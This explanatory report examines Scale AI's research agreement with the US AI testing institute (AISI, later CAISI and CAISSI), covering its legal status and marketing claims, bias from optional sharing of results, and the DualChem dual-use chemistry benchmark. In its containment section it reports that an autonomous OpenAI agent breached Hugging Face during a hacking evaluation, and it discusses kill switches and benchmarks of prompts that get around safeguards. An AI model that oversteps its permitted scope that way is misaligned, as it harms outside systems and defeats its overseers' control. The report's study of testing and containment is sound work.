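# Scale AI's selection as a third-party evaluator for US government AI testing

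## The institute, Scale AI and outside testing of AI models

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that mainly supplies data for training AI models. In February 2025 it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a small government body that tests advanced models. The two would write tests together, and Scale would run them for developers who volunteered. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, Scale was the first third-party evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. A third-party evaluator tests models that it neither develops nor uses. The US government has few testers of its own and many firms would like to do the work, so Scale's selection raises the question of what role the other firms will have.

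### The institute and its three names

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety. Two days later, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the administration announced a new AI safety institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) lists the institute's tasks as helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and giving researchers environments in which to test them. The department planned from the start to draw on outside expertise, including from industry.

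The institute was part of NIST, which publishes guidance that companies may follow or ignore. Legislators of both parties seem to prefer it that way. "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations," the legal analyst Thomas Leithauser told News From The States. The institute therefore had to ask developers for access to their models. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that set up a framework for access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. That November the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the memoranda did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left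 out other frontier developers (the makers of the most capable general-purpose models).

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, about three weeks before Scale's announcement. The institute continued, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* replaced the language of safety with that of national security and put cyber, biological and chemical risks first. It also promised voluntary agreements with private "developers and evaluators", so the plan still included outside testers.

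The institute got its third name after a September 2026 order in which Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By 12 October, news reports such as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Only the wording seems to have changed. The mission on NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

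The institute could not compel a developer to submit a model under any of these names. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other partners got them. Section 3(c) rules out reading that framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service identifies a weakness in the voluntary approach, since a major developer may decline to take part. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies had a legal duty to listen to the centre, and that no statute codified its responsibilities.

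The US government did have some power over AI models. Transformer also reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and that the centre was only marginally involved in the decision. Congress may yet combine testing with the power to block models. In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious proposals, none yet enacted, for a Commerce Department regulator that could evaluate advanced models and stop dangerous ones (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Throughout the period relevant to Scale, developers took tests because they chose to or because they thought refusing unwise.

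### Scale AI in February 2025

Alexandr Wang founded Scale in 2016 and still ran it when it signed with the institute. AI models learn partly from examples that people have written, labelled or ranked, and Scale organises people to produce such examples in bulk. A funding round in May 2024 valued the company at about $13.8 billion, and very little of that value had to do with public safety testing. Bloomberg later put its revenue for that year at around $870 million.

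It did have a foot in that business. Many frontier developers wrote their own safety criteria and then had Scale's experts apply them, as the company explained in *SEAL* (2023), the post that launched its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. The launch came on 8 November 2023, a week after the announcement of the institute. Summer Yue, who had worked on Google's Bard chatbot, came in to lead the lab. Scale wanted it to build tests for dangers that Biden's order had listed, such as AI-enabled biological materials and cyberattacks, and to establish benchmarks together with standard-setting bodies. Something like the 2025 agreement was evidently what the company had in mind from the beginning. (Its description of itself in the same post as the "leading test and evaluation partner" of frontier companies is advertising, and nobody independent appears to have ranked the field.)

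Scale also had ties to the federal government. Wang testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee in July 2023, and the company signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments that September. In 2024 the Defense Department gave it a one-year contract to develop a way to test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

When the institute chose Scale AI in February 2025, the company was clearly an incumbent in training data, and it already had customers and federal contacts that a new testing firm would need years to acquire. It was also a privately held company, less than ten years old and dependent on venture capital, and its evaluation lab had existed for fifteen months. Describing the choice as a large firm beating a startup is therefore too simple. Scale's main advantages predated the choice, which complicates any attempt to measure its effect. If the company won more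 testing work afterward, it might well have won some of that work anyway.

### What testers do

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its newly finished model could help someone break into a company's computer network. An outside organisation builds 100 practice systems and hides a short string of text, a "flag", in each. The model gets a point for every flag it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, uses this format extensively, as it explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

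The 100 exercises and their scoring rule form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can compare models. Evaluation is a broader term for any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might include the benchmark, but also several days of probing by security experts, or a trial comparing people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only a search engine. Pre-deployment testing takes place before the model is released to the public. Held-out data are exercises that the tester keeps private, because a model that saw the answers in training can score well without having the skill.

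If the model finds 30 flags, that number depends partly on the tester. A model often does better with the right tools, better instructions or a little extra training, so a tester who makes less effort will report weaker results. The AI Security Institute says it is still a long way from being able to claim that its tests show the most a determined user could get out of a system, and it warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. Its own testing ranges from light automated tests, which take a few days, to expert work lasting several weeks. It also considers the science too new for anyone to certify a model as safe.

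Test results depend on the tester's skill and effort, so competence matters a great deal when governments choose testers. Independence also matters a great deal because, in the AI Security Institute's view, much of the legitimacy of outside testing comes from the absence of conflicts of interest. There are also tests that most private firms cannot do. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory reviews by the National Security Agency, argued in November 2026 that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government's own, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

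### Four relations between a government and a tester

Officials and companies tend to call any arrangement between them a partnership. The word covers at least four kinds of arrangement, which differ in who gains.

One is joint research, in which a public laboratory and an outside party work out methods together. US laboratories usually do this through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which is not a purchase contract. NIST announced a CRADA between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the agreement's purpose as finding ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Partners in such work mostly gain knowledge, though they can also mention their work with the government to future clients.

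In a purchase, which is more familiar, an agency pays for defined work, as the Pentagon did with Scale in 2024. Only the winning bidder earns revenue from it, at least until the contract ends.

Under accreditation, a government sets criteria for testers and vouches for those that meet them, so that third parties can rely on its approval. Federal AI testing had no accreditation system in mid-2026, but the draft Great American AI Act shows how one might work. Transformer reported that under the draft the centre would license independent verification organisations to audit models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. That requirement would create demand for licensed auditors, making a licence worth far more than a research agreement. The licence's value would depend on how many the government grants and how hard they are to get.

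The loosest relation is permission to take part, as in NIST's AI consortium, which was founded in 2024 and had about 280 members by May 2026. As MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) explains, the consortium takes letters of interest from organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, and selects them first-come, first-served. These terms exclude almost nobody, and membership may not be worth much. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had shared no records of the group's meetings or accomplishments.

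Permission can still be valuable when it is scarce. Executive Order 14409 provides for "trusted partners", chosen jointly by developers and the government, who see powerful models early. The stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure. Even without payment, early access gives these partners an advantage over competitors who have to wait for the release. FedScoop called Scale "authorized", which suggests accreditation, but the joint writing of tests looks more like research. Only the terms of the agreement can settle which it was.

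### Measuring a model and containing it

All the work described so far is measurement. Containment is the separate job of keeping a running system within the limits its operator has authorised, for instance by cutting it off from other networks, monitoring what it does or making sure somebody can shut it down. The term "containment startup" covers the young companies that sell tools or services for this.

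The two jobs can even conflict. Edwards reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards, because the testers want to see the full extent of any dangerous capabilities. Scores from such tests describe the model, not how well its usual safeguards work. Similarly, the mathematics, reasoning and coding tests that Scale and the institute planned would not help a customer isolate an AI agent from its payroll system. A government that chooses Scale to write benchmarks therefore does not appear to have taken a sale away from a company that makes isolation software.

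There is some overlap between measuring AI models and containing them. The AI Security Institute treats the strength of safeguards as a separate subject for testing, and SEAL's original plans included red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A startup that sells such security testing could well bid against Scale. Companies that measure models and companies that contain them may also draw on the same safety budget at a developer, or the same investors, although this would be much harder to demonstrate.

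Anyone who tests AI models for hacking ability needs good containment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation of the agent's hacking ability. The breach helped prompt a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require large developers to maintain the means to stop their systems. This is a requirement to contain systems, not to measure what they can do. According to details in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that occurs within structured testing, even though the Hugging Face breach began there.

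### How to recognise entrenchment

Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a firm has because somebody chose it, and not because its work is better. An official announcement is poor evidence of it, since agencies announce a great many partnerships that lead nowhere. Four questions, put to each case of selection, get closer to the matter:

- Did the choice exclude others? A single contract does, for as long as it runs. An agreement that the agency can repeat with any qualified firm may not.
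- Did it give the chosen firm access, money, data or standing that rivals could not get? Standing is the slippery one, because a firm can advertise a government's approval well beyond what the government approved.
- Did later awards follow from it? That they came afterwards is not enough, especially for a company that was already winning federal work.
- Did a rival lose business because of it? This is the hardest to show. It takes an identifiable competitor that was selling the same service and lost a customer, a contract or an investor to the firm that the government had picked.

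## The February 2025 agreement and what approval meant

Scale AI announced the agreement on 10 February 2025 in a post that is still the fullest public account of the terms. Scale promised that developers of any size could use the tests that SEAL and the institute would write together. A developer that volunteered could test a model once and, "if desired", send the results to the institute and its counterparts abroad, which then formed a network of ten nations.

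Scale said only that the subjects "may include" mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are general skills that developers want to improve anyway. The institute's own priorities were different. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser there, listed them in a podcast episode, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to develop further AI in harmful ways. Coding is somewhat relevant to the last two, more so than mathematics.

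Scale could have offered something closer to that list, since SEAL had already worked on tests of dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. The most likely reason for the milder subjects is that Scale was addressing developers, and it told them they could use the results to improve a model's performance before release. The first joint test, DualChem, came out in October 2026 and covered chemistry. The government chose that subject, according to Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

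### Partner, approved or authorised

Scale called the arrangement a partnership in its post. On the same day, it advertised "AISI-approved AI model evaluations" on its blog index, *Company Updates & Technology Articles*, and claimed these were already setting a new standard for pre-deployment testing. FedScoop called Scale authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. A partner, the maker of an approved product and an authorised agent have different roles, and a developer or customer deciding how far to trust a test result would want to know which role Scale had.

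"AISI-approved" is the hardest of these descriptions to defend. Approval normally means that someone has checked a finished product against a standard. Scale's own post made clear that the joint tests were still to come on 10 February, and the first appeared more than twenty months later. The label may have referred to SEAL's existing tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult question set Scale had built with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. But Scale did not say that the institute had reviewed those tests, and the institute does not seem to have published any criteria for approving a test.

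The word "authorized" does not appear in Scale's post. FedScoop's reporter worked from a release Scale had shared in advance, so the word may have come from the release or been her own summary. She quoted Summer Yue of Scale and nobody from the institute. Other trade coverage used milder terms. CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Partners with Scale AI on AI Model Testing* (2025) described a collaboration, and ExecutiveBiz's *Scale AI, USAI Safety Institute Partner to Advance AI Model Evaluation* described a partnership, but both also relied on Scale's material.

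NIST does not appear to have issued any statement about the agreement, and the only public copy of the advance release seems to be Scale's post. This is a little odd, because NIST publicised its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, 2024) and later one with a small nonprofit (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). Officials may not have wanted attention at a time when Biden's AI order had been revoked and their institute's future was uncertain. Practically everything the public knows about the agreement comes from Scale, either directly or through reporters.

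There also seems to have been nothing to authorise. The institute had no power to require testing that it could delegate to Scale, and Scale needed no permission to test a model at the developer's request. The agreement could still give Scale tests that government scientists had helped to write and a route by which results might reach the government. It also gave Scale a reason to use the institute's name in its marketing, which Scale did on the first day.

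### What the law says about the agreement

FedScoop reported in October 2026 that the agreement was a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), a post by Scale's research lead on the project, also called it a CRADA and said it was signed in February 2025. Congress created CRADAs in 1986. The rules for them are in section 3710a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, and four are relevant to Scale.

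The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds". The outside party may contribute all of these as well as money, which the laboratory may use to hire people for the joint project. In principle, a company could pay for the government staff it writes tests with, though nothing public suggests that Scale did so.

Congress excluded procurement contracts from the definition of a CRADA, so an agency may not use one to buy AI tests. A CRADA can cover testing and evaluation, according to the *Contracting Cone*, a guide from DAU, the US military's school for procurement staff. An agency may therefore use one to work on AI tests with a company.

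The section does not require a laboratory director to advertise an agreement or consider rival candidates before coming to terms with a willing partner. The head of the agency may reserve 30 days to reject or change the agreement.

The director must "give special consideration to small business firms" and to consortia that include them when deciding which agreements to enter. The section does not define this consideration or provide a remedy for a small firm that thinks it received none. Scale was too big to be an obvious beneficiary, and the institute has apparently never said whether it considered smaller firms.

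Signing a CRADA is not much of a distinction in itself. NIST says in its guidance that "virtually any organization" may enter into one. Organisations that joined the institute's consortium had to sign one unless the law barred them, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*. The consortium alone must therefore account for many CRADAs. Scale was an early member, so it had presumably signed a consortium CRADA before it got its own.

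NIST's standard form, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), sets out what each side will do in an attached research plan and lets the parties vary the standard terms. If the institute promised Scale any exclusive role, the promise would be in that plan, which neither side appears to have published. A section of the U.S. Code requires NIST to keep a record of the agreement but does not require NIST to publish it. The section also allows a laboratory to withhold commercially sensitive findings from joint work for up to five years, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

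In procurement terms, the government did not pick a vendor. The institute bought nothing from Scale under the agreement and could not have done so, and the statute did not prevent it from signing a similar agreement with a competitor the next day. It later signed an agreement with OpenMined, although OpenMined's work on confidentiality is a different job from Scale's.

That answer may only partly reassure a small testing firm. An agency that wants to buy something normally has to advertise and compare offers. Because no federal money goes to the partner in a CRADA, the agency can skip both steps, and a competitor might learn of the opportunity only from the announcement. Scale could also sell its services to developers. The ban on payment applies to money from the laboratory, and section 3710a does not stop a partner from charging third parties. Scale's post gave no price, but if developers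 valued tests with the institute's name on them, Scale would have acquired, without bidding, something to sell that its rivals did not have.

### How the institute came to choose Scale

The only account of the choice comes from Scale. Fenkell told FedScoop that the idea arose from the company's contact with the institute when the institute was being established. According to Fenkell, Scale had the skill and capacity to build good evaluations, while the government had expertise in the risks and could bring people together. This account is plausible, given how early Scale had started SEAL. The company also publicised its membership of the new consortium, where it said it would help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI.

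Neither Fenkell nor the company's 2025 post mentioned an open call or another candidate. There may have been informal conversations with other testers that nobody has described. On the available evidence, though, the agreement grew out of a relationship, and a firm without the staff to attend meetings in Washington in 2023 and 2024 would have had little chance of forming one. A small firm could at least have made contact by joining the consortium.

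After it was renamed CAISI, the institute gave outsiders a more public way to get involved through a page titled *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, where AI experts could offer their help. The page's examples of ways to take part were federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits. None of these fits a startup with a product to sell, though they were only examples.

At least one person, Knight, moved from the institute to Scale. She joined the institute early on, and by June 2025 she was Scale's lead for machine learning safety and evaluations. At the institute she had worked with the network's nine other countries on a joint testing exercise. She said in the conversation with Frazier and colleagues that companies should not have to sign up to ten different evaluations in ten countries. Scale's offer to test once and share the results across the network follows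 the same reasoning.

This proves very little about the choice. Knight did not say when she changed jobs, and no public account of the agreement connects her with it. Few people understand AI testing and few organizations do it, so some movement between those organizations is to be expected. Congress did foresee the general problem. Section 3710a requires agencies to check that their conduct rules cover former employees who negotiate these agreements with their old agency. It is unknown whether NIST had any reason to apply such rules here.

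Scale also had a possible conflict of interest, because it made its money by selling training data to the developers whose models it would test. According to NIST's description of its cooperative research programmes, a CRADA must "present no conflict of interest for NIST or its research project staff". That condition does not address a partner's conflicts. The institute could have dealt with Scale's position in the research plan, or refused the agreement on other grounds, but the published condition did not require it to do either.

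### The case for leaving tests to outsiders

Scale AI argued that the arrangement was in the public interest. Without outside testing, it wrote, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive and would probably still fall short of demand. It proposed that the government create benchmarks and "independent entities" do the technical work.

Part of this is clearly right, because there is a strong case for sharing tests. In a made-up example, a good test costs $1 million to write and $20,000 to run on one model. Writing it once and running it on 50 models costs $2 million. If ten governments each write their own version and run it on the same 50 models, the total is $20 million, and every developer has to deal with ten testers.

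However, the saving would be the same whoever ran the tests. A government laboratory could run the shared test on all 50 models for the same $2 million if it had the staff, and so could five private firms with ten models each. To justify using a private firm, Scale must also argue that companies can hire testers and expand faster than a federal agency can, which seems likely enough. But that would justify letting any competent firm run the tests, and Scale itself refers to "independent entities" in the plural.

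Countries may also want different tests. In November 2026 Scale published a benchmark it had developed with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes the benchmark's 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. The project partly fulfils Scale's hope of working with other members of the network, but US developers will save little by sharing results from a test of Singapore law.

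Events since February 2025 have weakened the claim that Scale would spare the government an in-house service. According to NIST, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with frontier developers by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That April it had also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Scale and the institute did not publish their first joint test until October 2026, so any relief from outside testing in the fifteen months to May did not come from a published joint benchmark. Britain did its testing in-house from the start, and its AI Security Institute says it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023.

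A defender of Scale could reply that these evaluations covered the wrong companies. The institute had direct agreements with frontier developers but not with firms of 20 employees, which Scale promised to serve. If hundreds of these small firms wanted tests, they would overwhelm an institute that had managed about 40 evaluations. This reply depends on how many small developers wanted to be tested, and Scale gave no figure for the "growing demand" it mentioned.

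Scale's emphasis also changed. In 2025 it had argued that outside testing would save the government from building its own testing capacity. In October 2026 Fenkell told FedScoop that governments evaluating AI need their own tests, because models learn the widely distributed ones. He offered to build more such tests, in any domain officials cared about, to give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". The newer position is easier to defend, since an agency that relies on outside tests still needs people who can judge their quality. It also describes a different business, with the government as the natural customer.

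The institute could not pay Scale under a CRADA, and Scale did not explain who would pay to test small developers' models. If the developers paid, Scale would depend on the firms it tested. If Scale covered the cost itself, testing would continue only as long as the company found it worthwhile as research or advertising.

### A small developer's route

A hypothetical company called Larkspur has 20 employees and a new model that helps people write software. It wants outside evidence that the model is good before releasing it. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Larkspur has no agreement with the institute, so in spring 2025 it writes to Scale.

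The two firms first agree on confidentiality terms and a price. Larkspur then lets Scale query the model over the internet, much as a customer would. Knight said in the podcast that such testing reveals nothing about a model's inner workings, and that testing before release usually involves confidentiality agreements. Scale runs the joint tests, in coding and perhaps mathematics, and sends back the scores. Suppose the scores are poor, so Larkspur spends a month training the model further and asks for another round, in which the model scores higher.

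Larkspur can now send the institute both sets of results, only the better set, or nothing. The institute can use any data it receives in its work on standards and policy. It does not issue a licence in return, and Larkspur can release the model either way. Scale's announcement did not include a pass mark or a certificate. While at Scale, Knight opposed requiring any particular score. She thought evaluations were too unreliable for that, and that a requirement would probably hold back innovation without making AI much safer.

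Larkspur would benefit mainly by getting a second opinion from people who test models for a living. It might also use the results in its sales material, although the announced terms did not cover what a developer could say about them. A customer who read there that Larkspur had passed "AISI-approved" tests could easily conclude that the government had examined the model, even if no official had ever heard of it.

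Most of the practical details in this story are guesses, because Scale promised to publish them "in the coming weeks" and does not seem to have done so. No real developer is known to have used the channel like Larkspur. Neither Scale's posts about its work with the institute nor FedScoop's coverage names one. Scale ran DualChem on more than 30 models, but it did not say that their developers had asked for this. The absence of names is only weak evidence that no developer used the channel, since the terms allowed a developer to test a model without making that public. When FedScoop asked about other work with the institute, Fenkell said that Scale could not share details. In the first half of 2025, Knight said that Scale was working with the American and British institutes and "conducting some preliminary research", which does not sound like a busy testing service.

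### What the institute sees when sharing is optional

Suppose the channel did attract customers, and ten developers each tested one model. The institute sets a pass mark so that it can compare the models, and six pass. Developers are more willing to share good results, so five of the six whose models passed send their results to the institute, along with one of the four whose models failed.

| | Tested by Scale | Shared with the institute |
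|---|---|---|
| Models that passed | 6 | 5 |
| Models that failed | 4 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 83% |

Every report the institute receives is accurate, but the institute still gets the wrong picture. It also learns about only one of the four failures, and failures are the results that a body looking for dangerous models most needs to see.

The error arises because successful developers are more willing to share their results than unsuccessful ones. The true odds of a pass are 6 to 4, or 1.5. Successful developers share at a rate of 5 in 6 and unsuccessful ones at a rate of 1 in 4, so the successful are 3⅓ times as likely to report. The institute therefore sees odds of 1.5 × 3⅓, or 5 to 1. Low participation alone would not cause this error. If half of each group shared, the institute would receive three passes and two failures, which gives the correct pass rate of 60%.

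Scale compared its tests to college readiness exams. The comparison also fits in a way the company may not have intended, because American applicants can often choose which scores a college sees. But an admissions office knows roughly how many people apply and can ask for more scores, whereas the institute would not have known how many models Scale had tested.

Requiring developers to share all their results might achieve nothing while testing itself remains voluntary, because the four developers who kept their results back could skip the testing. The institute would then receive the same six reports and see the same 83%, and the three of those four whose models had failed would lose a private warning they might have acted on. Optional sharing has an advantage here, since a developer that finds a fault in confidence can still fix it.

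A less demanding improvement would be for Scale to tell the institute how many models it had tested, without naming them. If the institute knew the total was ten, it would know that four results were missing. The true pass rate would be 50% if all four were failures and 90% if all four were passes. That range is wide, but it includes the correct figure and would give officials a reason not to rely on the 83%. If Scale regularly reported total passes and failures, still without names, officials could calculate the 60% rate. The terms Scale announced included neither kind of count.

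## DualChem, the first published result

Scale published its first joint benchmark with the institute on 28 October 2026, more than twenty months after announcing their agreement. DualChem tests how AI models handle "dual-use" chemistry questions, whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or somebody planning harm. Sehwag summarised the design and results in a post that accompanied a longer paper, and FedScoop spoke to her and Fenkell before the release.

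### What is in the test

DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory work, from designing molecules to making and purifying them. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them before inclusion. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, where much the same process can produce a good material or a bad one.

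The ambiguity is deliberate. A person with bad intentions has little reason to announce them, so a test containing only openly malicious requests could miss the cases that matter.

Sehwag calls DualChem one of the first benchmarks for such situations, which is fair if the claim is limited to ambiguous questions. Tests of dangerous scientific knowledge are not new. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a benchmark covering 12 disciplines, lists several predecessors. One, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, including chemistry. Others use lists of regulated substances or prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The *SciHazard* team criticises this earlier work for testing factual recall more than realistic misuse. DualChem partly addresses that criticism by using questions a working chemist might ask.

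DualChem also seems hard enough to be useful. Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best got about 67%. In biology, by contrast, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks were no longer useful for telling models apart.

How impressive 50% is depends on the question format, which Sehwag's post does not give. Random guessing would score 25% if every question had four options, but almost nothing if models had to write their own answers.

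### Which differences the scores can support

The post gives no margins of error, but they can be estimated by treating the 600 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. A model that scores *p* then has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/600), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 2.04 percentage points and the margin is 4.0 points either way. At 67%, the margin is 3.8 points. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives slightly larger margins, 4.2 to 4.6 points, for four models on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, as expected for a test with fewer questions.

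The 17-point gap between the best models and the average is much too large to be sampling error. If 30 models all had a true success rate of 50%, the expected top score would be only about 54%.

If two models score near 50% and their errors are unrelated, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 5.7 percentage points, so scores of 50% and 54% would not establish which model was better.

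Comparing the models question by question can be more precise, because they all took the same test. Suppose one model gets 402 answers right (67%) and another gets 384 (64%). If 39 questions are answered correctly by only the first model and 21 by only the second, the margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 2.5 points, and the first model is probably better. If those counts are 109 and 91, the margin is about 4.6 points and the gap could easily be chance. A customer choosing between two models with close scores would need these question-level results as well as the totals. Thirty models also make 435 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 22 pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold.

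These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If Scale's chemists wrote them in groups of four, with each group covering one procedure, a model that got a procedure wrong would tend to miss all four questions about it. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the 4-point margin would grow to 5.5 points.

NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A model that gets 402 of DualChem's questions right has scored 67% on DualChem, whatever the margin of error. Its accuracy on the dual-use questions that chemists really ask could differ, depending on how well Scale's experts chose the benchmark's questions. The formula for the margin does not measure how well they chose, and adding more questions would not remove this limit.

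### Flagging a question and answering it anyway

More troublingly, models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and, in most of those cases, still gave a substantive answer. Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying a risk and refusing to answer.

A model can be right to answer a flagged question, because all the questions have legitimate uses. A model that refused them all would be little help to a graduate student. Two models could each refuse 10 of 100 flagged questions, with one refusing the ten that chemists consider most dangerous and the other refusing ten at random. The second would give much less protection, despite having the same refusal rate.

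Scale's evidence suggests that current models are more like the second. Researchers would expect models to refuse when the risk is high and the benefit low, and to answer when the risk is low and the benefit high. "We actually don't see this dependency," Sehwag told FedScoop. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports a similar finding in computer security, based on 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities, each with three phases from analysing the flaw to writing a working attack. It concludes that current models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. This makes it less likely that Scale's result is due only to the questions it used.

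Scale also asked models to rate the severity of scenarios that experts had labelled benign or harmful, and the ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' judgements. This result is harder to interpret because experts may disagree among themselves, and no model can match two chemists who label the same scenario differently. Scale does not report in the post how well its experts agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch is due to the models.

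### Why accuracy does not measure help

Sehwag told FedScoop that her team also wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice gets from a model. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with the model and without it, which the model's own score cannot measure.

For example, if a model answers 67 of 100 questions correctly, two people who copy all of its answers can still gain different amounts. One who could have answered 50 correctly with a search engine gains 17, and one who could have answered only 20 gains 47. Real users would also ask unclear questions or reject correct answers, so their gains could be smaller.

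Scale measured uplift by testing people. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks, and about 48% with a language model's help. This 16-point gain is better evidence of how models might help people than the models' own scores are. But people with chemistry degrees are not novices, and Sehwag's post does not report how many took part or whether those without a model could search the web.

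The uncertainty in the gain depends heavily on the number of participants. If Scale compared two separate groups, and scores within each had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the gain would be about 7 points with 40 people in each group. With five in each, it would be around 20 points, and the whole gain could be chance.

An earlier Scale study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), offers a clearer comparison. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Something similar may have happened with DualChem, where the assisted chemists scored 48%, well below the best models' 67%. Those two scores are only loosely comparable, because the post does not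 specify which model the chemists used or whether their tasks came from the same 600 questions.

Answering questions about an experiment is also different from carrying it out. In a 2025 study by Active Site, access to language models did not improve novices' performance in a biology laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. This supports the use of DualChem, which measures how often answers are right, because wrong answers were one of the obstacles. DualChem cannot show whether a person with the right answers would overcome the other obstacles, which may include a lack of hands-on skill.

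At least one developer has used more than question tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on WMDP's chemistry questions, but it bases its conclusion about biological weapons partly on a trial that measured uplift in people. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft guidance describes automated benchmarks as less effective for evaluations that involve people.

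Trials with people are the obvious alternative, but they have their own difficulties, which *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines at length. Less than four weeks after DualChem came out, the institute requested comments on NIST's draft guidance for measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Who did what

According to Fenkell, Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The choice fits the institute's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models (NIST AI 800-1), which has an appendix on chemical and biological risks. Specialists from the institute and elsewhere in government then advised on the test's scope and question categories. Scale provided the resources to build the test, ran it on the models and published the results.

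Fenkell said that the government has to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions. This division is sensible, and it suits Scale, which would like to build similar tests for other parts of government. But the test already contains some policy judgements. An expert who labels an ambiguous scenario "harmful" has to decide how much danger is acceptable for a given benefit, and officials might decide differently. Although the government influenced the categories of question, neither Scale nor FedScoop mentions officials reviewing the individual labels.

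The institute does not appear to have published its own account of DualChem, so it is unclear whether officials consider the test good enough to use in their own evaluations or simply helped Scale design it.

### Who controls the questions

Fenkell stressed that the questions are held-out data. Neither he nor Sehwag said who owns them or whether the institute has a copy. The agreement may settle this, but its terms are not public.

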